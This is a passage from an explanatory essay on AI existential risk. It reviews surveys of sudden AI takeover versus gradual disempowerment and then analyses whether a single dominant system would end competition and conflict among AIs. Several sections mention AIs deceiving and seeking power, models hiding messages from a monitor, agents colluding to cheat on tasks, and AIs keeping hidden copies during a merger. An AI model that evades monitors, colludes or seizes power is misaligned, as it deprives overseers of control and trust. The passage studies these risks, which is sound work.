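Step 2 can reconcile estimates that look inconsistent. If the forecaster who gave 60% to each scenario meant stand-alone risks, the chance of avoiding both is 40% × 40%, or 16%. The total risk is then 84%, or 42% for each scenario.

A harder case is someone who gives 50% to sudden takeover, 45% to gradual disempowerment, 20% to power concentration and 25% to none of these, which adds up to 140%. If the first three are stand-alone risks, the chance of avoiding all of them is 50% × 55% × 80%, or 22%, which is close to the stated 25%. Each hazard is proportional to −ln(1−P), where P is the stand-alone probability, and dividing the remaining 78% in that proportion gives corrected figures of about 36%, 31% and 11%. This person probably has a coherent view but has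 reported it in the wrong form.

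## Do forecasters rate both high, and why?

Published surveys do not show that many forecasters rate both scenarios high. Most collect a single estimate that covers every way of losing control, so someone who gives a high answer might fear a sudden takeover, gradual disempowerment or both.

The most widely used question, from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered that version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly reworded version and averaged 50.5%. People who chose to attend were probably already more worried, though AI had also advanced since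 the 2023 survey.

### The 2021 scenario survey

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance about separate scenarios in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide 100% probability among five named scenarios and "other". In "Superintelligence", a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The closest match to gradual disempowerment was Christiano's "whimper". The other three were a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and Christiano's "bang".

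The medians for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The named scenarios' medians are similar partly because disagreements between researchers cancelled out. Few individuals rated the scenarios about equally likely. About 64% gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario had at least one researcher who gave it 70% or more.

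The format also forced a trade-off, because the six shares had to add up to 100%. A reader asked whether people who favoured one scenario tended to favour another, and was told that the correlations were weak. They would probably have been weak whatever people believed. Since the total is fixed, its variance is zero. If each share has variance v and the average covariance between two shares is c, then 6v + 30c = 0, so c is −v/5 and the average correlation is −0.2, even if nobody has any opinion about how the scenarios are related.

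The categories also obscured mixed paths. The "whimper" excluded any case in which "Superintelligence" or the "bang" also occurred, so if institutions eroded for ten years and one AI then seized power, that future would count only as a takeover.

These were also shares of the total chance of an AI catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that the same respondents put that chance at about 10%, again as a median, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. A typical respondent would therefore have given "Superintelligence" and the "whimper" roughly 1% each, which is not high.

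The survey is now mainly useful as history. It shows that worries had already spread beyond a single system by 2020, because 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that these respondents may have found a fast takeoff as plausible as before but come to expect another catastrophe first.

### How many people could rate both high?

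In February 2026, people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%.

This was also a single number, but it limits how many of them could rate both scenarios high. If the scenarios are mutually exclusive, the less likely one can make up at most half of a person's total.

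| To give each scenario at least | A person's total must be at least | Share of the 59 with such a total |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 25% | about half |
| 25% | 50% | about a quarter |
| 35% | 70% | 15% |

The true shares are probably lower, because the question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, including nuclear war, and few people would split their total exactly in half. So if "high" means at least 25% for each, no more than about a quarter of an unusually worried group could qualify. By the same reasoning, at least half of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave the less likely scenario 2.5% or less. These limits apply only to permanent disempowerment, which is what the question asked about, so someone who expected gradual disempowerment to be temporary could still rate it higher.

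The leaders also rated whether problems should get more or less money and effort, on a scale from −2 to +2. Takeovers by humans using AI scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on them. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, mostly because of lower ratings from people who expected AI that can do over 90% of jobs to arrive after 2032. The written results give no score for gradual disempowerment.

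These scores are a poor guide to what the leaders think is likely. At least one respondent said that all the problems deserved much more support and that their answers reflected which seemed most neglected. Someone could consider an AI takeover the greatest danger and still want the next dollar to go elsewhere. A critic complained that the organisers had selected people with similar views and had recommended readings that promoted work on human takeovers. The organisers replied that many people had probably answered before doing the reading.

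### Separate risks, separate experts

A newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), gives separate figures for several related risks. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, first if governments and companies carried on as usual and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. The survey ran over three rounds so that the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers.

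| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |

The table is weak evidence that experts fear takeover and gradual disempowerment about equally, because its categories don't closely match the two scenarios. "Competitive dynamics" meant a race in which developers release unsafe AI, which could lead to either scenario. "Power centralisation" included groups of people growing rich and powerful through AI they own, which need not involve losing control to AI. Overreliance on AI, which is arguably closer to gradual disempowerment, came eighth when the experts picked their top three concerns but twentieth by severity.

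Each expert also estimated only the risks they knew well. If one group studies misalignment and another studies the concentration of power, both averages can be high even if nobody rates both risks high. Readers also can't combine the figures as if the risks were independent because, as Saeri and colleagues warn, the catastrophes are probably correlated. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, so assuming independence would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85% or more (1 − 0.9^18).

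The threshold for a catastrophe was also low by the standards of this debate. Either more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion qualified. Saeri and colleagues note that in tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths, forecasters estimated a 0.01–0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030.

### People who give separate figures

The few individuals who have published a figure for each scenario mostly rate one as more likely than the other. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter put the chance of "something in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration or the loss of democracy at about 40%. The same person gave a direct takeover by scheming AIs a 20% chance, or perhaps 10% with safeguards designed to contain them. These figures add up to 50–60%, so they are consistent even if the outcomes exclude each other. But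 the 40% also covers futures in which a few humans keep control, so the figure for gradual disempowerment alone must be lower, possibly much lower.

In another online exchange, one participant put misaligned AI takeover at around 40% and thought people were unlikely to lose control to AI in any other way. The other put extinction at 15–30% and expected permanent disempowerment in about 90% of the remaining futures, or 63–77% overall. The second comes closest to rating both risks high, although extinction is not the same as a sudden takeover.

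Not all forecasters rate both risks high. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment as ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Duvenaud is harder to classify, because his 70–80% chance of doom by 2100 covers both scenarios. He told Wiblin that by "doom" he meant a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if people survive in some form, such as poor digital copies that nobody runs. He worked on the more sudden kind of risk at Anthropic and remains very worried about it, so he may well rate both high. But his total would also fit 65% for one and 10% for the other.

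### Different questions, different definitions

Some people who appear to rate both scenarios high are probably giving each probability under a different assumption about alignment. The usual argument for expecting a takeover assumes that alignment fails, while the most distinctive argument for expecting gradual disempowerment assumes that it succeeds. For example, someone might give alignment an even chance of success, takeover a 60% chance if alignment fails, and gradual disempowerment a 40% chance if it succeeds. They might mention the 60% and the 40% in conversation, but their overall probabilities are 30% and 20%.

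Different time horizons cause similar confusion. Saeri and colleagues asked about the period to 2030, while Duvenaud was thinking of 2100. If Todd is right that gradual disempowerment would take five to ten years, a 2030 deadline excludes most of it but leaves time for a takeover that lasts months. This could explain some of the disagreement between surveys, but not why one person would give both scenarios a high probability by the same date.

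Definitions matter at least as much. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" means extinction to some people, and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others. The February survey had a more precise question, but respondents still differed over what counted as disempowerment and whether it would be bad. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another said that a future didn't count as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like those alive today remained.

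The two people in the online exchange may have been picturing many of the same futures. The first counted it as a takeover if AIs captured governments through careful planning, without violence, in ways that citizens would object to if they understood. But it wasn't a takeover if the AIs ended up with everything through trade. The second considered only what people had left at the end, regardless of how the AIs came to power. On that test, humanity is disempowered even if it lives comfortably on Earth while AIs get nearly everything else in the universe. A third participant replied that it would be no tragedy if people got 10% of the galaxy and AIs got the rest.

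With definitions this loose, people can count the same future twice. An AI that wins over officials until they approve whatever it suggests could raise someone's estimates for both takeover and gradual disempowerment. Definitions can also make an estimate very small. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few humans in power. Someone who classifies the first kind as misalignment and the second as power concentration will have little left to call gradual disempowerment.

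Of the five explanations, differing definitions have the most direct support, because respondents describe the problem themselves. But differing definitions could equally make people seem to disagree when they don't, so they aren't evidence that many people really rate both risks high.

### Shared causes and uncertainty about speed

Forecasters also have good reason to rate both high, because the scenarios share some causes, especially very capable AI and governments that fail to control it. One leader in the February survey gave an argument that supports both scenarios equally well. The leader wrote that competition between companies and countries would lead people to build superintelligence, and could not see how humans would then stay in control.

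The figures from Saeri and colleagues fit this explanation. The experts expected the same precautions to reduce all 24 risks, and to roughly halve the figures for misalignment and competitive dynamics. This suggests the experts see weak governance as a common cause. However, risks that start higher have further to fall, and Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot separate this effect from a belief that the precautions would work particularly well.

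Beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive explain little of the difference in people's risk estimates. In the February survey, people who expected it sooner tended to give a higher chance of extinction or disempowerment, but the correlation was −0.25, so timing accounted for about 6% of the variation. Most respondents gave dates between 2030 and 2035, and the link might be stronger in a group that disagreed more about timing. In such a group, a shared cause such as expected timing could make estimates of sudden takeover and gradual loss of control rise together, even if each person treated the two scenarios as rivals.

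Uncertainty about takeoff speed can also lead people to take both risks seriously. If someone thinks a fast takeoff would probably end in a takeover by one AI and a slow one in gradual disempowerment, but doesn't know which to expect, they should give substantial probability to each. Such uncertainty seems common. Respondents to the 2021 survey rated their confidence in their own answers at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. In January 2026, Kokotajlo, who is best known for a fast scenario, had a central 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence that ran from 2027 to 2195, although he has since shortened his forecasts. A range that wide probably includes some very slow takeoffs.

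But uncertainty about speed only affects how a person divides their total risk estimate between the two scenarios. A high total needs another reason, such as expecting weak governance at any speed, so the two explanations work best together.

### Do people adopt a package of worries?

A less flattering explanation is that people join a community that worries about AI and adopt most of its concerns at once, without weighing each one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some evidence that beliefs about AI come in clusters. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, mostly researchers, and 111 responded.

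Field found that beliefs fell into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated and that anyone could switch off a misbehaving AI. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, and to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

The clusters are fairly loose. The belief that human-level AI is too far away to worry about correlated at 0.33 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so each accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other. Field says that the view that AIs might deserve moral concern correlates minimally with other beliefs, but in his own data it also correlates at 0.33 with expecting AIs to have self-preservation drives. This could mean that people adopt the two beliefs as a package, since an AI's welfare and its danger are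 separate questions. It could also be sensible reasoning, because an AI with drives of its own is a better candidate for moral concern than a tool is.

Field did not ask about sudden takeover or gradual disempowerment, and his clusters don't closely match them. For example, someone who sees AI as a tool could still expect gradual disempowerment. One respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI rather than from structural harms that accumulate slowly. That person apparently treats the two risks as rivals.

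People who knew technical terms from AI safety were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that sceptics may be unfamiliar with the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and they may also pick up their friends' opinions along with the vocabulary. Field also had respondents read a short passage, either a warning about AI or an ordinary news article, and their views hardly changed in either case. Arguments therefore seem unlikely to convert people quickly, but the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of spending years in a community.

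Some evidence also counts against the package explanation. Astral Codex Ten reports that respondents to the 2021 survey worried slightly more about scenarios in their own line of work, perhaps 15% compared with 10%. Policy people leaned towards war and misuse, while technical people leaned towards alignment failures. If everyone had adopted the same package, their occupations should have made no difference. People may well adopt packages of worries, but there is only weak evidence that this leads them to rate both scenarios high.

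### What would tell the explanations apart?

A useful survey would ask the same people about both scenarios, with clear definitions, the same deadline for both, and a separate category for paths that combine them.

| Possible explanation | Extra question | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Different conditions or horizons | Both probabilities if alignment succeeds and if it fails, and by several dates | The high figures appear only under different conditions or dates |
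| Overlapping definitions | Which scenario each of a dozen short stories belongs to | People who rate both high put many stories in both |
| A shared cause | How likely very capable AI and effective regulation are | People who agree on these answers show no link between the two estimates |
| Uncertainty about takeoff speed | Both probabilities for a fast takeoff and for a slow one | Takeover is high only if takeoff is fast, and gradual disempowerment only if it is slow |
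| A package of worries | How serious other problems are, such as AI's use of energy | People who rate both high also rate unrelated problems high |

A shared cause and a package would both make the two estimates rise together, so telling them apart takes a calculation called a partial correlation. Let r be the correlation between the two estimates across people, and let a and b be each estimate's correlation with a third belief, such as the chance of very capable AI by 2035. The correlation that remains among people who agree on the third belief is

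(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.6 and r is 0.36, no correlation remains, so the shared belief could account for the whole pattern. If r is 0.6, the remaining correlation is 0.38, and something else must link the two estimates. That might be a package of worries or another shared cause that the survey didn't cover.

Researchers would have to publish individual answers, because averages cannot show whether the same people rate both high. They could start by looking in Saeri and colleagues' public data for experts who rated both misalignment and power centralisation. They would also need to survey people outside AI safety, because even a large majority among the leaders at a summit on existential risk would show only which views are common at such summits.

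Defining the gradual outcome precisely may be the hardest part. Duvenaud told Wiblin that one of his co-authors, the chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus, was helping to develop a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Such an index could give forecasters something definite to predict, but Duvenaud admitted it is very hard to define what it means for a group to want something and be unable to get it.

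## Would a single dominant system end competition and conflict among AIs?

Competition drives much of the gradual scenario, so a world without it might seem safer. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2014 that competition will eventually destroy everything people value unless a "Gardener" who shares human values controls the universe. This Gardener would be a singleton, though not necessarily a single AI.

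Competition among AIs could do harm through selection or through conflict. Competitive selection changes which agents exist, because those that gain power or copy themselves most effectively come to dominate, whatever they value. Multi-agent conflict means war, coercion or failed bargaining between AI systems or the groups that use them, and it destroys things that both sides wanted. Either can happen without the other. A cheap shop can drive a good one out of business without violence, and two countries can fight for years without changing what either values.

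### How selection works

Selection requires that agents differ, that they pass their traits on to copies or successors, and that some traits produce more copies than others. Nobody has to want the result. Suppose one in every thousand AIs devote themselves entirely to making more of themselves, and leave 2% more copies per generation than the rest. Their descendants will outnumber all the others after about 350 generations. That would take almost 9,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than seven years with a new generation every week.

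Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI will meet the conditions for natural selection. Developers build many different systems, base new ones on those that did well, and abandon the rest. He expects competition between companies and between armies to favour AIs that replace people, deceive others and gain power. AIs that look after themselves would tend to outlast AIs that make sacrifices for humans.

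But as long as people choose among AIs, selection could equally favour helpful and honest ones, just as dogs have thrived by being friendly to humans. The argument is stronger for a later stage, when AIs choose their own suppliers and design their own successors, and people no longer see most of the options.

Some early evidence comes from a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a review of what can go wrong when AI systems interact. AI agents played a game over many generations, and later agents could inherit the strategies of successful earlier ones. Each agent gained by being selfish, but all did better if everyone cooperated. Agents running on Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. Those on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, while those on Gemini often fell below 60%.

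The same selection pressure therefore led to different results, depending on what the agents were like at the start. But each population ran on a single model, so the experiment doesn't show whether cooperative agents would survive alongside ruthless ones, the case that worries Hendrycks.

### Could selection remove what people value?

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) makes the classic argument that only a singleton can control selection. Bostrom was arguing against the view that evolution has led to better things so far and will probably continue to. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of planets, observers on the remaining 0.1% would look back on a long record of progress, so that record is weak evidence about what comes next.

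Bostrom imagines people who have "uploaded" themselves, so that they run as software and can copy themselves at will. To save effort, they start hiring specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then to put their thoughts into words, and finally to make their personal decisions. Those who insist on thinking for themselves lose ground to those who don't. The result could be an enormously wealthy and complex economy with no conscious beings left to enjoy it. In a milder version, the workers are still conscious, but the most successful ones do only dull, repetitive work.

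Evolution hasn't eliminated apparently useless human activities such as dancing and telling jokes. One explanation is that they advertise health and intelligence, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts that this will preserve such activities, because software doesn't need to attract a mate. An auditor could also check its abilities with fewer resources than a display would require, much as bank managers already judge a customer's wealth by account statements rather than a Rolex.

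Couldn't people who value fun simply pay for it? Bostrom gives three reasons why this might not be enough:

- Agents that care only about growth might become powerful enough to rob the others, by force or by lobbying for unfair laws.
- Values can drift. If some fun-loving agents or their descendants lose interest in fun, at least as many have to move in the other direction to make up for it.
- A million people might all want there to be happy beings in the distant future, yet each of them would make almost no difference by contributing, so they might all spend their money on something else.

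Bostrom considers two remedies. The first is to prevent dangerous variants from arising, for example by checking every copy against the original. But agents also change as they learn and combine with one another, and stopping that would require a society in which nobody could experiment. Dangerous variants also already exist, since some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Bostrom therefore prefers the second remedy, which is to leave variation mostly alone and change which traits succeed. A government could tax the outsourcing of mental work and subsidise minds that still enjoy themselves.

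A single country couldn't maintain this tax for long. Countries without it would grow faster, so selection would resume among countries instead of among individuals. A government that expected this might scrap the tax before another country overtook it. A singleton could maintain the tax because it would have no rivals to fall behind.

A singleton is by definition the world's only top power, so there can be no variation among top powers. Within its territory, variation, copying and unequal success can all continue. Bostrom's remedy acts on unequal success, and works only while the singleton keeps applying it.

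He claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that selection won't destroy what people value. If selection would destroy it, he thinks a singleton is the only long-term solution.

### Patience might be enough

Bostrom's argument depends on the assumption that caring about anything besides growth slows an agent down. Christiano disagrees. He thinks evolution mostly favours patient agents that want resources, and has little effect on what they eventually do with those resources. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that an agent that wants to fill the universe with happy lives has as much reason to expand quickly as one that only wants to expand, because it can create those lives later.

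Suppose three agents start with equal resources, and each can earn 50% a year on what it has. The table shows how each agent's share of the total changes.

| | Start | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only to grow, and reinvests everything | 33% | 42% | 49% |
| Wants happy lives eventually, and reinvests everything for now | 33% | 42% | 49% |
| Wants happy lives now, and spends a tenth of its income on them | 33% | 15% | 2% |

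Selection works against the third agent because it is impatient, not because it is kind. The second agent keeps up with the first indefinitely and can turn half the world's resources into happy lives whenever it chooses.

Christiano's strategy-stealing argument applies the same reasoning to people and their AIs. In 2019 he argued that people who start with 99% of the world's resources could expect to keep 99% of the long-run influence if their aligned AIs can match whatever unaligned ones do. The name comes from a proof about board games, in which the first player can borrow any winning strategy the second player might have. On this view, a multipolar world doesn't need a singleton, but aligned AIs have to compete almost as well as unaligned ones, or institutions have to make up the difference.

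Christiano grants that selection could favour particular values if agents can't delegate reliably, or if it is very expensive to build systems whose values stay the same, but he thinks this is unlikely. The exception is essentially Bostrom's point about drift, and it means the argument depends on how well alignment is solved.

People are also more fragile than the AIs they would be competing with. They need food and clean air every day, so they can't reinvest everything. An enemy can threaten to take these things away, whereas an unaligned AI might have nothing comparable to lose.

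Even if the strategy works, an agent that postpones happiness until there is nothing left to acquire might have to live exactly as a pure growth-seeker would for millions of years. Christiano accepts that selection may eliminate some selfish values while leaving preferences about distant generations mostly intact. That can reassure someone who mainly cares about the far future, but it probably shouldn't reassure someone who wants a pleasant life for themselves and their grandchildren, so Bostrom's worry remains for them.

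### Why AIs might fight when both would prefer a deal

Patient opponents can still go to war, even though war is wasteful and some settlement should usually leave both sides better off. According to Hammond and colleagues, uncertainty about the other side and the inability to make believable promises are widely recognised as two of the main reasons opponents fight anyway.

Suppose two AIs, A and B, both want a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, even if it won. A doesn't know how strong B is. B is equally likely to be weak, in which case A would win 70% of the time, or strong, in which case A would win 30% of the time. A weak B would expect to gain 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting, and a strong B would expect to gain 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

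A could offer B 0.6, which B would accept whether it is weak or strong, leaving A with 0.4. If A offered 0.2 instead, a weak B would accept, leaving A with 0.8, but a strong B would fight, leaving A with an average of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The lower offer gives A 0.5 on average, so A makes it, and half the time there is a war. B can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would say the same.

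Perfect information doesn't guarantee peace either. Suppose two AIs, A and B, will divide a prize worth 1 tomorrow, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. Each knows exactly how strong the other is, but B is improving faster. A has a 60% chance of winning a war today, so fighting now gives it an expected 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. By tomorrow, its chance will have fallen to 20%. B could then expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting and won't settle for less, so A attacks today because it can expect at most 0.3 if it waits.

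This result is also bad for B, which gets only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from a war today. Both would gladly agree to a deal that gives A 0.6 tomorrow, but A knows that B will then have no reason to keep its promise.

In general, if p₁ is A's chance of winning today, p₂ is its chance tomorrow and c is the cost of fighting to each side, A attacks when

p₁ − c > p₂ + c

In other words, it attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. In the example, the chance falls by 0.4 and the combined losses are 0.2. If each side lost 0.3 instead, the total would be 0.6 and A would wait. Very destructive weapons can therefore prevent war, as long as both sides understand how destructive they are.

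Hammond and colleagues mention a theory that the First World War broke out partly because Germany feared Russia's growing power and Russia had no credible way to promise not to use it later. That shift in power took decades. If AI companies or countries can gain a large advantage within months, their rivals may face the same problem with far less time to negotiate.

A singleton would solve the problem by making B keep its promise, or by ensuring that A and B were never separate.

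### What experiments have found

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any failure to cooperate when cooperation could have made at least one side better off and no one worse off. This includes overfishing as well as war. They distinguish conflict from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal get in each other's way, and from collusion, in which AIs cooperate when people want them to compete.

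A 2024 study by Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on sharing fish in a lake, grazing on common land and limiting pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. In another 2024 study, by Rivera and colleagues, AI agents ran eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated conflicts in some way, and arms races began even from neutral starting conditions.

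These results are now weak evidence about AI, because the models are more than two years old and newer models have far surpassed them. The wars were also imaginary, and a model trained on thousands of stories about international crises may escalate because that fits the story.

The best evidence of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which started using automatic pricing software in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with competition. Without being told to collude, the software could learn that high prices were profitable as long as its rival kept them high too.

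More capable models may be better at colluding in secret. Motwani and colleagues asked one model to hide a message for another in ordinary-looking text while a third model monitored the exchange. GPT-2 couldn't do it, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time, and GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time. A more recent and more worrying example of unwanted cooperation came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI worked together to cheat on tasks.

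Miscoordination is probably the easiest problem to fix. Hammond and colleagues trained one model to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. A shared rule would presumably have prevented most of these failures.

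*Institutional AI* (2026) builds on this distinction to argue that technical standards can reduce miscoordination, but that conflict and collusion follow from agents' goals and so will happen under some conditions regardless of safety training. "Regardless" seems too strong, because the agents running on Claude kept cooperating for generations in a game that rewarded selfishness. Training can evidently affect how agents respond to the same incentives.

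Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each AI with its owner isn't enough to prevent conflict. If two countries want the same territory, two perfectly obedient AIs may fight over it on their behalf. A single dominant system would end that fight, but it would end collusion among AIs only in the way a merger ends a price-fixing cartel. If people were relying on AIs to check one another, they would be left with no independent check.

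### Could many AIs keep the peace without a singleton?

AIs may have ways of making deals that people lack. One AI could let another inspect its code or run tests on a copy of it. In the first bargaining example, A would then know whether to offer 0.2 or 0.6, and there would be no war. An AI could also prove that it had deleted a rival's secrets after an inspection, while human inspectors can't choose to forget what they saw. But an inspection might show a rival how to attack. Hammond and colleagues say that many of the results on this kind of transparency are still theoretical.

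When the balance of power is shifting, B could compensate A in advance. Suppose B irrevocably gives A something worth 0.3 today. If A then gets 0.3 in tomorrow's settlement, it ends up with 0.6, which is better than the 0.5 it would get from attacking. B ends up with 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is also better than war. Any transfer worth between 0.2 and 0.4 would work, unless it changed who would win, as giving A a large number of chips might.

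The AIs could also merge. If A and B replace themselves with one system that gives A's goals a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4, both do better than they would by fighting, and neither is left to break the agreement later. The AIs that create Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* do something similar. But the merger has to be secure from the start, because either AI might keep a hidden copy of itself.

Similar AIs might also cooperate because they are similar. Suppose two copies of one model must each choose between cooperating and cheating, and can't communicate. Each might reason that the other will probably make the same choice, so if it cooperates, the other probably will too. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, and it gives AIs that think very differently from each other little reason to cooperate.

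The ability to make binding promises can also cause conflict, because it makes threats more believable. If A and B each commit irrevocably to taking at least 0.6 of the prize, they guarantee a war. Each has a reason to commit first, which Kokotajlo has called a commitment race. A commitment can also outlast the reasons for it. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. It made the threat of retaliation more credible, but it also made a false alarm more dangerous.

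Keeping a person in charge doesn't always help. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system targeted a British plane. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it, and both people on board the plane died.

Christiano expects conflict to become less intense in the long run, as society gets better at enforcing deals and at understanding what the other side knows. The total risk of a ruinous war depends heavily on how quickly this happens. If the risk is 10% in the first decade and halves every decade after that, the total never exceeds 19%. If the risk stays at 10% per decade, the total reaches 65% within a century. Christiano says that the world can't have a cold war every century with increasingly powerful technology.

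Partial agreements could keep the peace for a long time without creating a singleton. For example, a treaty that limited only the most destructive weapons would reduce the risk of war, but competition over everything else would continue, and so would selection.

A more complete agreement begins to resemble a singleton. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom considers a war in which agents can commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance. Some of those that still value fun might join the winning side on good terms and then be safe forever. He counts the resulting alliance as a kind of singleton because it can enforce basic laws on all its members. He recommends forming a singleton without fighting the war first.

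The claim that only a singleton can solve these problems is partly true by definition. If all the top powers bind themselves permanently and can enforce the agreement, they have created a singleton, even if no single AI is in charge. The main disagreement is over how much the agreement must cover. People who trust Christiano's argument about patience think it can cover fairly little, mainly not destroying the world. Those who share Bostrom's worry would also want it to control which kinds of agents can spread.

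### Would competition waste most of the future's value?

In June 2026, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward asked people online whether they agreed that "multipolar worlds will compete away >90% of net value that would otherwise be preserved" (*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, 2026). Full agreement meant certainty that this would happen. They worked for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that tries to make AI systems care about all sentient beings.

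Eight people commented on the statement. They are far too few and self-selected to show what AI researchers think, but their comments show where people disagree. One agreed strongly. Another agreed as strongly as the scale allowed and said even this was an understatement, because a multipolar world could produce suffering much worse than a mere loss of value. A third pointed to models of AI races in which competition destroys most of the future's value, at least in the worst cases, and leaned towards thinking that AIs would be worse than governments at coordinating.

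On the other side, one person thought even halfway reasonable groups could have smart AIs negotiate for them. This commenter still expected humanity to lose 90% of the possible value because people would choose the wrong goals, which could happen with any number of powers. Two others doubted the world would stay multipolar. One expected something like Consensus-1, and the other expected either a dominant winner or more cooperation in the long run. The remaining two said bad outcomes weren't inevitable and that they didn't know enough to answer.

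CaML ran a larger survey a month later, with 1,444 votes from the public and a panel of 14 researchers, but none of its 15 statements was about multipolar worlds.

A 90% loss is large compared with what ordinary bargaining failures would cause. The war in the earlier example wastes 0.2 of a prize worth 1. It would take eleven such wars in a row, each fought over what the last one left, to waste more than 90%. A single war could do it if the weapons were destructive enough. Selection could too, if the agents that people care about ended up with less than a tenth of the resources they would otherwise have had. The statement seems too confident as a general prediction, since it requires negotiation and patience to fail almost completely.

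Whether a singleton would end competition also doesn't settle which world is preferable, because a singleton might have bad values. Suppose a multipolar world would keep 10% of the possible value, while a singleton would keep all of it if its values were good and none otherwise. The singleton is then better in expectation only if its values have more than a 10% chance of being good. Someone as pessimistic about alignment as MIRI could believe that competition would waste nearly all the possible value and still have no reason to prefer a singleton.

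### What a singleton removes, and for how long

One reason Bostrom has given to favour a good singleton is that it could solve coordination problems. Some of those problems disappear as soon as there is only one power at the top, but others disappear only if that power governs well and lasts.

| Danger | Would a singleton remove it? |
|---|---|
| War between the world's top powers | By definition, while the singleton lasts |
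| Selection among the world's top powers | By definition, while the singleton lasts |
| Selection among the agents it governs | Only if it keeps control of which agents spread |
| Fighting among the agents it governs | Only if it can enforce its laws on all of them |
| AIs cooperating against people | No |
| Accidents between automated systems | No, though common standards would help |

Automated systems can cause accidents without being political rivals. In May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and high-speed trading programs made the fall worse by reacting to one another. A singleton that ran the economy through many fast, separate programs could have the same kind of crash.

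A singleton's stability matters most for holding back selection. A singleton that collapses after a hundred years may still have prevented a century of war, but once it is gone, the agents that care only about growth can start spreading again and may eventually displace everything else. For Bostrom's remedy to work permanently, the singleton has to survive attacks by those who want to prevent or overthrow it and avoid being changed from within by the agents it is supposed to control.

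## What dangers would a single dominant system bring instead?

The stability that a singleton would need to hold back selection would also protect its mistakes. When a government adopts a disastrous policy today, its citizens can emigrate, other countries can put pressure on it, and its officials can see that a neighbour is doing better. A singleton would have no neighbours, so one error of values or judgement would apply everywhere. It could also lead to lock-in, meaning that nobody could change the regime or its values.

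In the 1480s the king of Portugal turned down Columbus, who got his ships from Spain a few years later. If one ruler had controlled all of Europe, a single refusal would have ended the project. (That would have been better for many of the people he reached, so a choice of sponsors can rescue bad ideas as well as good ones.)

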